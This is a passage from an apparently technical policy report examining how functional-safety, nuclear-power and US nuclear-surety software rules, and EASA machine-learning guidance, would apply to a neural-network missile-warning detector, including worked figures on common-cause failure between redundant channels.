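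But the narrower reading helps developers little, because the rest of the standard still applies. Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, because the standard expects software to be correctly specified, free of design faults, simple and predictable. A trained network falls short on these properties for much the same reasons as under DO-178C.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 reviews IEC 61508's software tables line by line and finds, as under DO-178C, that rules on coding and programming languages suit the libraries that run a network but are "very difficult" to apply to the model. Writing precise requirements is also difficult. A requirement to detect every pedestrian doesn't specify whether a person in a wheelchair counts as one, and a requirement to detect every launch doesn't specify which missiles, weather and viewing angles it covers.

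### The third edition and its technology classes

TR 5469 offers a way to sort AI by how well existing methods can deal with it. The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the same three classes, under the name *software technology classes*:

- *Class I*: developers can build and review the software using existing safety standards.
- *Class II*: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
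- *Class III*: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows a set of extra methods that would be.

TR 5469 also grades how the AI is used, from A1, where it can make decisions automatically within a safety-related system, to D, where it cannot affect the safety function at all. A detector that triggers an alert would be at A1. The "virtual operator" that the Space Force's TAP Lab wants would probably be at A1 too, because software that removes low-priority events could remove a real launch. At every level except D, training has to finish before the system enters service, which rules out a detector that keeps learning in operation.

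The report contains only advice. A joint group from the AI and functional safety committees is turning it into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The first part contains requirements and accompanies existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN. The third part, a set of examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC's comment period on it closed in April 2026.

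The 2025 drafts of IEC 61508 refer to TS 22440 but differ on class III. Part 1, which contains the general requirements, applies to class I software and, in combination with TS 22440, to class II software, but leaves out class III. In IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025), the software requirements apply to both class II and class III, although the foreword says that the material on AI is limited to references to outside guidance.

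The difference probably matters less than it seems. Developers have to use Part 3 together with Part 1, so the narrower scope would still constrain them. Even if the software requirements apply to class III, that class by definition contains software that nobody knows how to make safe enough.

The third edition is not yet in force. Voting on the final text of both parts closed on 13 November 2026, and a standards catalogue still lists them as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected date. IEC's public summary of Part 1's final text (2026) confirms that the scope now deals with technology classes but doesn't state whether class III is included.

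Under the draft of Part 1, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A contractor could therefore truthfully offer buyers a missile detector on a SIL 3 computer even if the network it ran was in class III.

### Which class a deep-network detector belongs in

Parts of one system can be in different classes. ISO/IEC TR 5469 puts the C++ libraries beneath a neural network in class I and considers deep learning models more likely to be in class II or III. A deep network that decides by itself whether infrared data show a launch belongs in class III for now, because its developers can't fully specify a missile plume and have too few real launches of the most important kinds to show that their data are representative. TR 5469 warns that adding more examples of common cases can steer a model away from rare but real behaviour.

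The best argument for class II is that missiles follow known laws of motion, so conventional software could check every track the network reports and reject those that no missile could fly. This extra method might control false alarms well, but it can't control missed detections, because the software has nothing to examine when the network reports nothing.

A conventional detector running alongside the network could catch some of those misses. In a chemical plant, designers can often let either of two such systems trigger a shutdown, since an unnecessary shutdown is mostly a nuisance. TR 5469 gives the less demanding usage level C to AI that clearly adds protection in this way and whose failure isn't critical. In missile warning, false alarms and misses are both dangerous. If either detector can raise the alarm, the network adds its false alarms to the conventional detector's. If both have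 to agree, a miss by the network blocks the alarm even when the conventional detector has found a real launch.

The class also depends on the target SIL, because class II requires methods that achieve the *necessary* reduction in risk. At SIL 1, where a low-demand function may miss up to one attack in ten, a strong programme of simulation and live testing might be enough to put the network in class II. At SIL 3, which allows no more than one miss in a thousand, the same network would still be in class III.

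## What nuclear power regulators require of safety software and say about AI

A reactor protection system does much the same job as a missile detector. It compares readings such as temperature and pressure with set limits, and shuts the reactor down without waiting for an operator when a reading crosses its limit. In both cases, real emergencies are rare, missing one could be disastrous, and people may not have time to check the readings first.

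Like a chemical plant, though, a reactor can safely shut down whenever the system is in doubt, and missile warning has no such safe option. The nuclear rules are therefore most useful to missile warning for their other main purpose, which is to stop one fault from defeating several safeguards at once.

Regulators want protection software to be simple enough that engineers can work out how it might fail, and predictable enough that it always responds within a known time. They also want it to be independent of the plant's other systems, so that one faulty sensor can't disrupt both the software that runs the reactor from day to day and the software that shuts it down.

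### Binding rules and guidance

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which is independent of the companies it licenses, makes these rules. The binding ones contain little about software. General Design Criterion 22 requires designers to use "functional diversity or diversity in component design and principles of operation" as far as is practical. Criterion 24 limits the connections between protection and control systems. Most of the detail is in standards and guidance:

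- *IEEE 7-4.3.2* sets criteria for computers in nuclear safety systems. The NRC endorses it, with some exceptions, in Regulatory Guide 1.152, which also covers access to those computers and their links to other systems.
- *Regulatory Guides 1.168 to 1.173* cover verification, configuration management, testing, written requirements and the software life cycle.
- *Branch Technical Position 7-19* tells NRC reviewers how to judge a design's protection against common-cause failure.
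- *IEC 60880*, an international standard, covers software for the functions that matter most to safety.

None of these bans trained models. But they call for written requirements that reviewers can trace through to the finished software, so a neural network would run into many of the same difficulties as under DO-178C. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, UK and US regulators suggest that standards such as IEEE 7-4.3.2 and IEC 60880 may apply to AI, or at least offer a starting point, but acknowledge that existing standards were not written with AI in mind.

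### Assuming that the software fails

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) states that digital systems, apart from a few simple ones, "cannot be fully tested". An undetected design fault can lead to a common-cause failure, in which all the redundant channels fail to act when they should, or all act when nothing is wrong. In missile warning, these would be a missed detection and a false alarm.

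The staff consider redundant channels vulnerable if they have identical requirements or designs, run the same software, or depend on each other in ways nobody has identified. Shared networks, processors and power supplies make such dependencies more likely.

The NRC doesn't expect applicants to calculate how likely such a failure is, because traditional design analysis can't predict it. Under a method published in 1994, analysts instead assume that the failure has happened and work out what would still protect the public. They look for two properties:

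- *Defence in depth* means having several layers of protection, so that an accident harms people only if all of them fail. In a reactor, the layers include the normal controls, automatic shutdown, emergency cooling and the operators.
- *Diversity* means doing the same job in different ways, such as backing up a digital shutdown system with an analogue circuit.

If a single assumed fault could defeat every layer, the design needs more diversity or some other protection.

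An assessor could do the same for missile warning by assuming that every learned component is wrong at once. The assessor would then check whether NORAD's commander could still get a correct picture, for example from a conventional detector whose reports don't pass through the models. This test doesn't need a failure rate for the learned detector, which is an advantage when engineers can't agree on how to measure one.

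The NRC is also more lenient about common-cause software failures. It considers them too unlikely to belong among the events that a plant must be designed to withstand, so applicants can analyse them using realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. That leniency would be harder to justify for a learned detector, because its makers expect it to get some inputs wrong.

The NRC has also been making digital upgrades easier. In 2023 its commissioners allowed applicants to use risk analysis to justify leaving out a diverse automatic backup. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed removing wording that seemed to prevent plants from installing digital protection systems without its prior approval. The proposal concerns digital equipment in general, and plants would still have to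 address common-cause failure.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

An obvious way to get diverse software is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system runs them together and accepts the majority answer. It works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in 1984 and reported the experiment in a 1986 journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They used a simple anti-missile program that had to decide from radar echoes whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal for the launch of an interceptor.

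Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version of the program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million simulated inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was correct on 99 percent of the inputs. But they tended to fail together. If their failures had been independent, about 126 of the million inputs would have caused two or more programs to fail. Instead, 1,255 did, and two of those caused eight programs to fail. A program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all 323 inputs on which one from the University of Virginia failed, although fewer than one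 shared failure would be expected by chance.

Some of the shared failures occurred because different programmers made the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding, not to the specification. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

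The experiment probably overstates the danger to a voting system, because Knight and Leveson counted an error in any of a program's 241 results per input as a failure. Two programs could therefore fail on the same input in different ways, which a comparison would reveal. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their finding might not extend to other programs and that it did not show N-version programming was useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study anyway, and they defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The study still makes it hard to assume that separate teams will make different mistakes.

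### The cost of shared failures

Suppose that two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, so that *p* = 0.001, and that the function is lost only if both fail. If they fail independently, the probability of losing the function is

*p*² = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. Engineers call this fraction *β* (beta). The probability becomes

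*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 = 0.0000509, or about one in 19,600.

The pair is now 51 times more likely to fail, although each channel is as reliable as before. The first term, for shared failures, accounts for 98 percent of the total.

| Share of failures in common (*β*) | Probability that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 |
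| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

If the same causes disabled a third channel too, adding it would lower the probability only to one in 20,000. Halving the shared fraction to 2.5 percent would lower it to about one in 38,500.

### Infrared and radar models

The two channels in missile warning could be a learned infrared detector and a learned radar detector. If the system confirms an attack only when both agree, the calculation applies to false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 events a year look something like an attack, and that each detector wrongly reports one in 1,000 of them as an attack (both figures are invented). The system would confirm a false attack about once in 1,000 years if the detectors' errors were independent, but about once in 20 years if they had 5 percent of their errors in common.

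Requiring both models to confirm an attack increases missed detections, because a miss by either model blocks confirmation. If each model misses one real attack in 1,000, the pair misses about one in 500, or slightly fewer if the models miss some of the same attacks.

Dual phenomenology protects against misleading sensor readings, such as sunlight on cloud, which doesn't fool a radar. It doesn't protect against two models that misinterpret accurate readings in the same way. Both kinds of sensor would correctly detect a satellite launch as a rocket, but if the training examples for both models included no launches from a new spaceport, both might report the first one as an attack. The radar model could also learn the infrared system's mistakes if engineers labelled old radar tracks with what the infrared system reported at the time.

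A fusion network, which takes in both kinds of data and gives one answer, would remove the second channel. If it were wrong about one event in 1,000, the system would confirm a false attack every year. It might well be more accurate than either separate model because it has more information, but it would have to be wrong less than once in 19,600 events to do better than the imperfect pair. Under the NRC's approach, assessors would assume that the fusion network had failed and check what was left, which would be nothing if the only route from the sensors to the commander ran through it.

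Developers could reduce the shared fraction by using different simulators, training data and sources of labels for the two models, and by using a few lines of conventional code to compare their answers. Nobody knows how low that would bring *β*. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and an unfamiliar missile could be hard for any model trained on familiar ones.

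### What regulators say about AI

The NRC began reviewing its rules for AI in June 2023 and published the assessment, by the Southwest Research Institute, in October 2024. The institute examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found potential gaps in 71 of the guides. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, most of the regulations require that someone or something carry out an action or calculation but don't specify how. A few do, such as the requirement that models of emergency core cooling use physics.

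The institute judged the guides on safety software adequate for AI, though they might need additions. It expected AI in safety systems to be "fully tested", including for malfunctions. That would be hard to achieve, since NRC staff say that most digital systems can't be fully tested. The institute also recommended fail-safe designs that recognise inputs unlike the training data and stop abnormal outputs from spreading. A missile detector could flag an unfamiliar plume this way, but someone would still have to decide whether to treat it as an attack.

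Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, described how an NRC group proposed to fill the gaps. The group preferred writing new guidance to writing new regulations, relying on industry-wide AI standards, or leaving things as they were. Dennis noted that without guidance, neither applicants nor reviewers can easily tell whether an application is complete.

The 2024 paper by the three regulators is more pessimistic about safety functions, though it is neither a requirement nor official guidance. According to the regulators, "no method exists to quantify the failure probability" of an AI component, and testing alone can't provide significant assurance for most AI systems. They therefore look to the design around the model for safety. Conventional software can limit the model's outputs to a range in which every output is safe. That could work for a network that adjusts a pump,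 but not for a missile detector, because none of its possible outputs is always safe.

The regulators also sort uses of AI by the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy. The most demanding category includes AI in "control and protection algorithms", where people may be unable to check an output before it takes effect. Officers check missile warnings but have only minutes to do so, which puts a learned detector close to that category.

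In the RegLab project, run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), regulators, plant operators and technology companies used a mock safety case to work through a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* gives their main conclusion, that being able to explain a model's output is not enough where the consequences for safety are high. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that they suggested checking the output against fixed rules or a physics model, and preventing the model's use outside the conditions it was trained on. The exercise shows what regulators would ask for, but not whether a real system could provide it, since the one studied was hypothetical.

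In November 2026 the NRC still described its rules as "generally sufficient" for AI, though it said some areas might need clarification. That judgement covers everything the agency regulates, including maintenance and radiation safety paperwork, so it doesn't mean a reviewer would accept a neural network in a shutdown system.

No nuclear regulator is publicly known to have accepted a learned model in a reactor protection function. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) concluded that emergency shutdown "does not seem ready" for AI, given that the industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital equipment there. Bye, who works on the NEA's Halden research project in Norway, sees more promise in running AI alongside a traditional system, with the safety claim based on the traditional system. A missile warning system built this way might be approved, but the approval would depend on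 the conventional detector, which the learned detector would have to be unable to block or override.

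## What US nuclear surety rules require of software and whether they reach missile warning

US nuclear surety rules cover nuclear weapons, so they might seem the obvious choice for missile warning. They also set detailed requirements for code, including which programming languages developers may use.

The US nuclear surety rules appear not to cover missile warning. They apply to software that carries out a human decision about a weapon, and warning software runs before anyone has made that decision. This is an inference from the Air Force's definitions, as no public document states it outright. If the rules did apply, a trained network could meet most of the requirements about code, but not the ones that require people to understand what the code does.

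### Four standards for weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards, which call for "positive measures" to:

1. prevent a weapon that is in an accident, or that a crew jettisons, from producing a nuclear yield;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or when a competent authority directs it;
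3. prevent any of those steps from happening inadvertently, in normal or credible abnormal conditions;
4. prevent unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon.

In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, an official said that the standards had not changed substantively since 1960. The reissued version adds a reference to digital means. The Air Force's manuals still contain the older fourth standard, which required only "adequate security", and the Pentagon lets the services keep their existing rules until they revise them.

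All four standards are about American weapons doing something that nobody authorised, and none deals with whether the information behind an authorised order is true. If a learned detector mistook sunlight on cloud for an attack, everyone believed the warning, and the President ordered a launch, the launch would apparently violate none of the standards. The President has sole authority to order the use of US nuclear weapons, so the order would come from a competent authority.

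### How the Air Force certifies an item

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), which also applies to the Space Force, describes the certification process. Its latest change, in March 2026, mostly updated references and added an online tool for tracking applications.

A certification plan lists the steps that each new or modified item needs. The first stage is *design certification*, which has up to four components:

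- The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center certifies that the item is compatible with the weapon.
- The Air Force Safety Center, which is independent of the programme, certifies that the design is safe.
- A surety group writes safety rules for the weapon system, and a senior Pentagon official approves them.
- The Air Force approves and publishes the technical orders, which are the instructions for using and maintaining the item.

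The second stage is *operational certification*. A unit trains its people, screens them for reliability and must earn a "Ready" rating in an inspection. Certified items then appear on a master list, and units may use only them in nuclear operations.

Two manuals contain the criteria for a safe design. The general one for weapon systems is DAFMAN 91-118, which the U.S. Air Force amended in *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023). It covers matters such as wiring, connectors and launch controls. For example, designers must ensure that no single operator can send the command that authorises and launches a missile. Safety design certification applies only to designs that affect nuclear surety. Assessors use the strictest criterion when several apply to the same issue.

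### Critical signals

The second manual is the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), usually known as DAFMAN 91-119. Its central idea is the *critical signal*, a deliberate action or message that helps ready, launch or release a nuclear weapon, or make one safe.

Suppose a bomber crew member uses a switch to prearm a weapon, a reversible first step. Software reads the switch's position and sends it as a message through the aircraft to the weapon. The crew member's action is the *human intent*, the change in the weapon is the *critical function*, and the critical signal travels from one to the other. Other critical signals authorise a weapon's use, launch, release or arm it, or validate its target's location. A *safing command* returns the weapon to a safe state.

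Software along this path is *nuclear critical* only if it can affect the signal. This includes components that interpret the message or could alter it without the receiver detecting the change, but not components that relay an encrypted message they cannot read.

The manual generally treats a lost launch signal as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem, because the weapon stays where it is. The dangerous failures are an unauthorised signal and a safing command that doesn't get through. The manual suggests, for example, a small, simple device that switches off all critical functions if the main processor stops sending it a regular "keep alive" message, which leaves engineers with less to prove about the main processor. Missile warning can't use this design, because a warning system that goes silent could be missing an attack.

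### Three kinds of check

The Air Force Safety Center decides which of three checks a piece of software needs. The first two take place alongside development, and the third follows a change to software already in service.

| Check | Software that needs it | Who carries it out | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis | Software that starts, affects or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with software that does | An independent organisation | Failure to meet the safety requirements, plus any unintended or malicious behaviour |
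| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation | Software that passes on critical signals or targeting data, supplies navigation data, or tests weapon components | An independent organisation | Failure to meet the safety requirements |
| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | Updated software that connects to nuclear critical software but isn't expected to affect critical signals | Usually the developer | Any effect of the update on critical signals |

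The independence rules bar the checkers from belonging to the same company as the developers and require them to sign agreements not to reveal their methods. A former checker can't join the development team for at least three years. When the checkers report a fault, they should not let the developers work out which test found it.

This secrecy would suit a learned detector well, because developers who know the test images can tune a model until it passes without making it any better at detecting missiles. The U.S. Air Force manual already has procedures for keeping a test set hidden.

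The cross-check is the hardest to pass. Its team writes its own requirements and procedures, looks for sabotage as well as mistakes, and must verify that the system performs authorised functions "and nothing else".

### Why warning software appears to fall outside

A critical signal begins with human intent. The warning chain ends with the President and advisers deciding what to do, so there is no intent for software to carry out until they decide. On this reading, a missile detector handles no critical signals, even if much depends on it.

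Under a note in the U.S. Air Force manual, aircraft mission planning software doesn't need safety design certification, even though it can help determine where a nuclear weapon goes, because the operator establishes human intent by entering the target into the weapon system. The same reasoning should put missile warning software outside the manual, since it is even further from the weapon.

The manual covers software that processes data to "Monitor the use of a nuclear weapon". This clause is almost certainly not about enemy weapons, although its wording might describe a satellite watching for enemy missiles. The clause refers to the chapter on critical signals for its meaning, and elsewhere the manual uses "monitor" for equipment that shows an aircrew the state of its own weapons.

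The manual also covers software that "interfaces with" software in the other categories. This clause would probably apply if warning software fed data directly to a launch control computer. In public accounts of the warning chain, however, the detector's output goes to people in command centres, with no direct link to launch software. Even if the clause did apply, it would achieve little for a learned detector, because it leads to regression testing. Testers would check that an update to the detector hadn't disturbed the launch computer's handling of critical signals, without testing whether the detector could tell a missile from glare.

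Other clauses would make such a link hard to build. The launch computer would have to check every message from uncertified equipment down to the bit, though a false alarm in the correct format would pass. Nuclear critical software also shouldn't take input from software that developers update by *continuous delivery*, meaning they release changes as soon as the changes pass their own tests. SciTec advertises continuous delivery for the FORGE ground system. The manual therefore restricts what warning software may connect to, even if it contains no requirements for the warning software itself.

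A detector that could start a launch sequence by itself would be initiating a critical signal and would need a cross-check. But the design would fail regardless of the network, because critical signals have to originate with a person. The manual also warns against systems that prearm a weapon automatically unless an operator intervenes.

### Warning within nuclear command and control

A stronger objection to this reading comes from the rules on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and equipment through which the President directs nuclear forces. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019) lists "situation monitoring" among the five functions of nuclear command and control, and defines it to include collecting and assessing information on adversary forces, which plainly covers missile warning. The 2014 edition of the same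 instruction named ITW/AA computers and missile-tracking systems among the systems that support NC3. If surety rules applied to everything in NC3, they would apply to missile warning.

US nuclear surety rules don't seem to reach missile warning. The 2014 edition made the Air Force's safety office responsible for ensuring that *nuclear weapon systems* meet the surety standards, and the 2019 edition also refers to nuclear weapon systems in describing the safety chief's job. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) defines such a system as a weapon and the means of delivering it, along with specialised support equipment, facilities, procedures, people and transport vehicles. Warning satellites and radars are not on the list. They might count as "specialized support equipment", but they would operate in much the same way if the United States had no nuclear weapons.

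The Air Force calls part of NC3 a weapon system, but under the 2019 instruction that part consists of communications equipment such as radios, terminals and conferencing systems, and explicitly excludes early warning radar. An older policy directive, the U.S. Air Force's *AFPD13-5* (2017), similarly counted NC3 among the weapon systems but put missile warning with the support forces, alongside tanker and transport aircraft. The Air Force has since replaced that directive, so it is only supporting evidence.

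The public rules support only the conclusion that DAFMAN 91-119, the software manual, was probably not meant for missile detectors. The Safety Center can decide which of the manual's requirements apply, and it could interpret the manual more broadly than the text suggests. The Department of Defense also leaves the safety and control of nuclear command and control to a separate directive, S-5210.81, whose prefix marks it as secret. That directive could contain requirements for warning software that outsiders can't see.

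### A network under the manual's clauses

Checking a neural network against the manual is still worthwhile, because an authority that wanted strict rules for warning software might borrow the manual's. Suppose engineers train a detector, freeze its weights and export it as a C program with the weights written in as constants.

The U.S. Air Force manual defines software to include data files, configuration files and external parameters that affect what a weapon system does. Every requirement for the software would therefore apply to a machine learning model's weights too, even if developers called them data. Under DO-178C, developers can at least try to avoid scrutiny by classifying weights as data.

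| Requirement | Result for the frozen network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ada, C or C++ | Pass | The finished network needs only simple arithmetic |
| No just-in-time compilation | Pass | Developers can compile the C program in advance |
| The same memory map on every run | Pass | Developers know the size of every layer beforehand |
| No self-modifying code | Pass | The weights sit in read-only memory |
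| Bit-for-bit comparison | Pass if the weights count as source code | Compilation is repeatable, but training often isn't |
| Traceability | Pass on paper | Functions trace to requirements, but weights don't |
| Source code intelligible and easily audited | Fail | Nobody can tell what most individual weights are for |
| Cross-check for unintended behaviour | Fail | Nobody can list everything the network might do |

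The first four requirements are about how a program runs. The manual prohibits *just-in-time compilation*, which translates code into machine instructions while the program is running, because the result can vary from one run to the next. Popular machine-learning tools often use it to gain speed, and engineers usually write the training program in Python, which isn't an approved language. Exporting the network to C avoids both problems. It also helps developers meet the requirement to review all the source code of any open-source software they use, since a few hundred lines of exported C are much easier to review than a large machine-learning library.

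A *memory map* shows where a program keeps its instructions and data. A frozen network always uses the same number of layers and weights, so its map can stay fixed, and the program never has to request more memory after it starts. A detector that kept learning in service would lose its certified status the first time its weights changed, because units may field only the exact configuration that the Air Force certified. The rule on self-modifying code also forbids a program to change its own instructions, though a developer could argue that weights are not instructions.

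The hardware could be a bigger obstacle than the programming language. The manual bans general-purpose computers from any component that affects critical signals. A ground station that ran its detector on ordinary servers would violate that clause whether the detector was a neural network or a set of hand-written rules.

### Rebuilding the software to compare it

At the end of either independent check, the checkers should rebuild the program and compare it bit for bit with the developer's version. A match shows that the version they examined is the one going into service. For a network written in C, the checkers would compile the same file with the same compiler and should get the same result.

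The result is less certain if the weights are a product of the build instead of part of the source code, because the checkers would then have to repeat the training. Training typically starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time. Engineers can control all of this if they plan for it, but otherwise a second training run will probably produce different weights. The two detectors might then fail the comparison on almost every weight even if they were equally accurate.

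The manual doesn't settle which view is right. It requires checkers to evaluate software at the source-code level, including tool-generated code, so they could accept the exported C file as the source. That would be easier, but the comparison would then exclude the training examples, where many of a detector's faults originate.

A perfect match does not show that the weights are good. The small network in the discussion of DO-178C missed very bright missiles because one weight was −10, which a computer stores in the usual 32-bit format as the hexadecimal digits C1200000. The comparison would confirm only that both copies contained those digits.

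### Tracing and reading a network

Developers have to trace the surety requirements down to the "lowest unit of software development", which the U.S. Air Force manual describes as typically a function or procedure. For a network, this is easier than meeting DO-178C's rules for low-level requirements. The whole detector might consist of three functions that load an image, calculate a score and compare the score with a threshold, and each could have a clear requirement. The trace would be complete but would stop at the function that contains all the weights.

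Neural networks are also hard to reconcile with another clause, which requires developers to break the software down by function and define how the parts interact. Training determines what each layer of a network does, so developers don't assign one layer to recognising cloud and another to recognising plumes. A single weight may also contribute to several tasks.

The requirement for intelligible source code raises the same problem more directly. A checker could easily follow the loop that multiplies inputs by weights, but reading every weight wouldn't let them predict which images would trigger a report. If the detector had a million weights, a modest number for an image network, and the checker spent ten seconds on each, the audit would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

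The manual marks its binding requirements with "shall" and a code showing who can waive them, but the clauses on intelligible code and bit-for-bit comparison use "should" and have no waiver code. A programme that can't comply with a requirement may also apply for a deviation. The Safety Center could therefore still accept an unreadable network if it found the other evidence convincing.

It would have less discretion over the cross-check, because the central requirement there is mandatory (a "shall"). The checkers would have to verify that the system does what it should and nothing else. A detector that reported a launch that didn't happen would presumably fail that test. Conventional detectors also make false reports, according to STRATCOM's instruction, so a strict reading would exclude them too. On a looser reading, checkers would look for behaviour that the designers didn't intend. They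 could do that for a conventional detector by examining its conditions one by one, but a network has no such list of conditions.

### The parallel with navigation

Under the manual, software that supplies navigation data normally needs a safety analysis and technical evaluation. It may not need them if the weapon system combines at least two independent sources that rely on different physical phenomena, such as an inertial system, which senses acceleration, and a radar. Dual phenomenology applies the same principle to missile warning by combining infrared and radar data.

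The software that combines the two sources doesn't get the same relief and "would most likely require an NSCCA" (nuclear safety cross-check analysis), according to the U.S. Air Force manual. Although each source protects against mistakes in the other, no later step protects against a mistake in combining them.

An authority that applied this reasoning to missile warning would set the strictest requirements for the software that combines infrared and radar data. It might accept lighter checks for a learned infrared detector and a learned radar detector, provided that their errors were independent. A network that fused the two kinds of data would need the cross-check, which is the check a network is least likely to pass. Developers would therefore have a good reason to combine the detectors' outputs with conventional code short enough for checkers to read in an afternoon.

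The manual covers navigation software because validating a target's location is itself a critical signal. It has no equivalent clause for deciding whether an attack is under way, so the navigation clause doesn't apply to missile warning. The clause still shows how Air Force safety engineers think about combining independent sensors when a nuclear weapon depends on the result.

### The rewrite of the manual

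The Air Force has been rewriting DAFMAN 91-119. More than 80 experts from the Air Force, industry and other parts of government met for three days to work on it (Segura, *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*). The meeting took place in June 2025, and publication was expected later that year, according to a photo caption in the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

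No new edition is publicly known. The current text, last changed in August 2022, doesn't mention AI or machine learning. Segura describes the rewrite as part of an effort to keep up with "emerging technology" and give programmes more flexibility in development, but doesn't mention AI either. A new edition could settle whether trained weights count as source code, but it would cover missile warning only if the scope clause or the definition of a critical signal also changed.

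## Aviation guidance written for machine learning

DO-178C has no objectives for training data, and the Air Force's software manual does not cover trained models. Aviation bodies have spent several years writing the missing requirements. Their central idea is *learning assurance*, which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in a model's data and training, and that the model will perform well enough on data it hasn't seen. DO-178C still applies to the code that runs the model.

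The most detailed public guidance on machine learning in aviation is a March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and its guidance for early applicants is not binding.

### Europe's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to those of each component, then up the right side as they test the components and finally the whole system. In a project that ended in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight software, added a second V for machine learning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting W. The first V produces a trained model on the developers' computers, and the second produces a working copy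 on the aircraft's computer.

Developers start by defining the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the model has to work. For a camera, the conditions might include weather, brightness and blur. The range for one condition can depend on another. The model's domain can also be narrower than the whole system's. For example, a landing aid might have to work in fog, but its vision network doesn't have to if another component takes over. Developers also have to plan how the system will detect inputs from outside the domain.

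The next requirements cover the origin of the data, the accuracy of the labels, and whether the examples are complete and representative. Complete data cover the whole domain. One way to check this is to divide the domain into boxes, such as one for each combination of altitude band and weather, and count the examples in each. Representative data contain the various conditions in the right proportions. EASA says that getting reliable information about how conditions are distributed is a major difficulty, and that most assessments will need extensive expert judgement.

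Developers then divide the data into a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to compare versions of the model, and a test set to judge the finished model. In safety-related uses, the test set can't share any data points with the other two. Ideally it consists of real data, with simulations to fill in cases such as flight beyond normal limits. If developers change the data or the training after a poor test result, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

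Before training, developers record choices such as the type of network and the penalty for errors. They also have to show that they can reproduce the training process. EASA doesn't accept models that keep learning in service. It requires developers to qualify the training software only to the extent that they rely on it as evidence. This eases the problem with training tools under DO-178C, but it means most of the evidence has to come from the finished model.

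The developers then verify that model by measuring its performance on the test set, and they pass the result to the safety engineers. They also check its *stability*, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise don't change the output much, and its *robustness* in adverse conditions. The robustness tests include rare cases within the domain, inputs from outside it and inputs designed to mislead the model. EASA also asks for a mathematical limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development.

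The second V begins with conversion, in which engineers remove the parts of the model used only in training, turn the weights into constants and often change the number format to suit the target computer. They have to list each change and confirm that it doesn't alter the model's behaviour by more than an agreed tolerance. A change that does alter it, such as deleting some of the weights, goes back to the first V.

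Finally, the developers verify the converted model. They run the test set again, explain any difference from the earlier results, and repeat the stability and robustness tests. They also test the model on the target computer and with the real sensors connected. The last step is a review of whether the operational design domain was right and whether the test data covered it.

In effect, EASA replaces coverage of the code with coverage of the domain. Checking domain coverage for the small network in the discussion of DO-178C would have shown that neither test used a brightness above 0.8. With infrared images, developers have to decide for themselves which conditions to cover.

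### A standard still in draft

EASA's objectives leave much of the method to the applicant. SAE International's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114, which together wrote the *Statement of Concerns*, are preparing a standard to fill in the details. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

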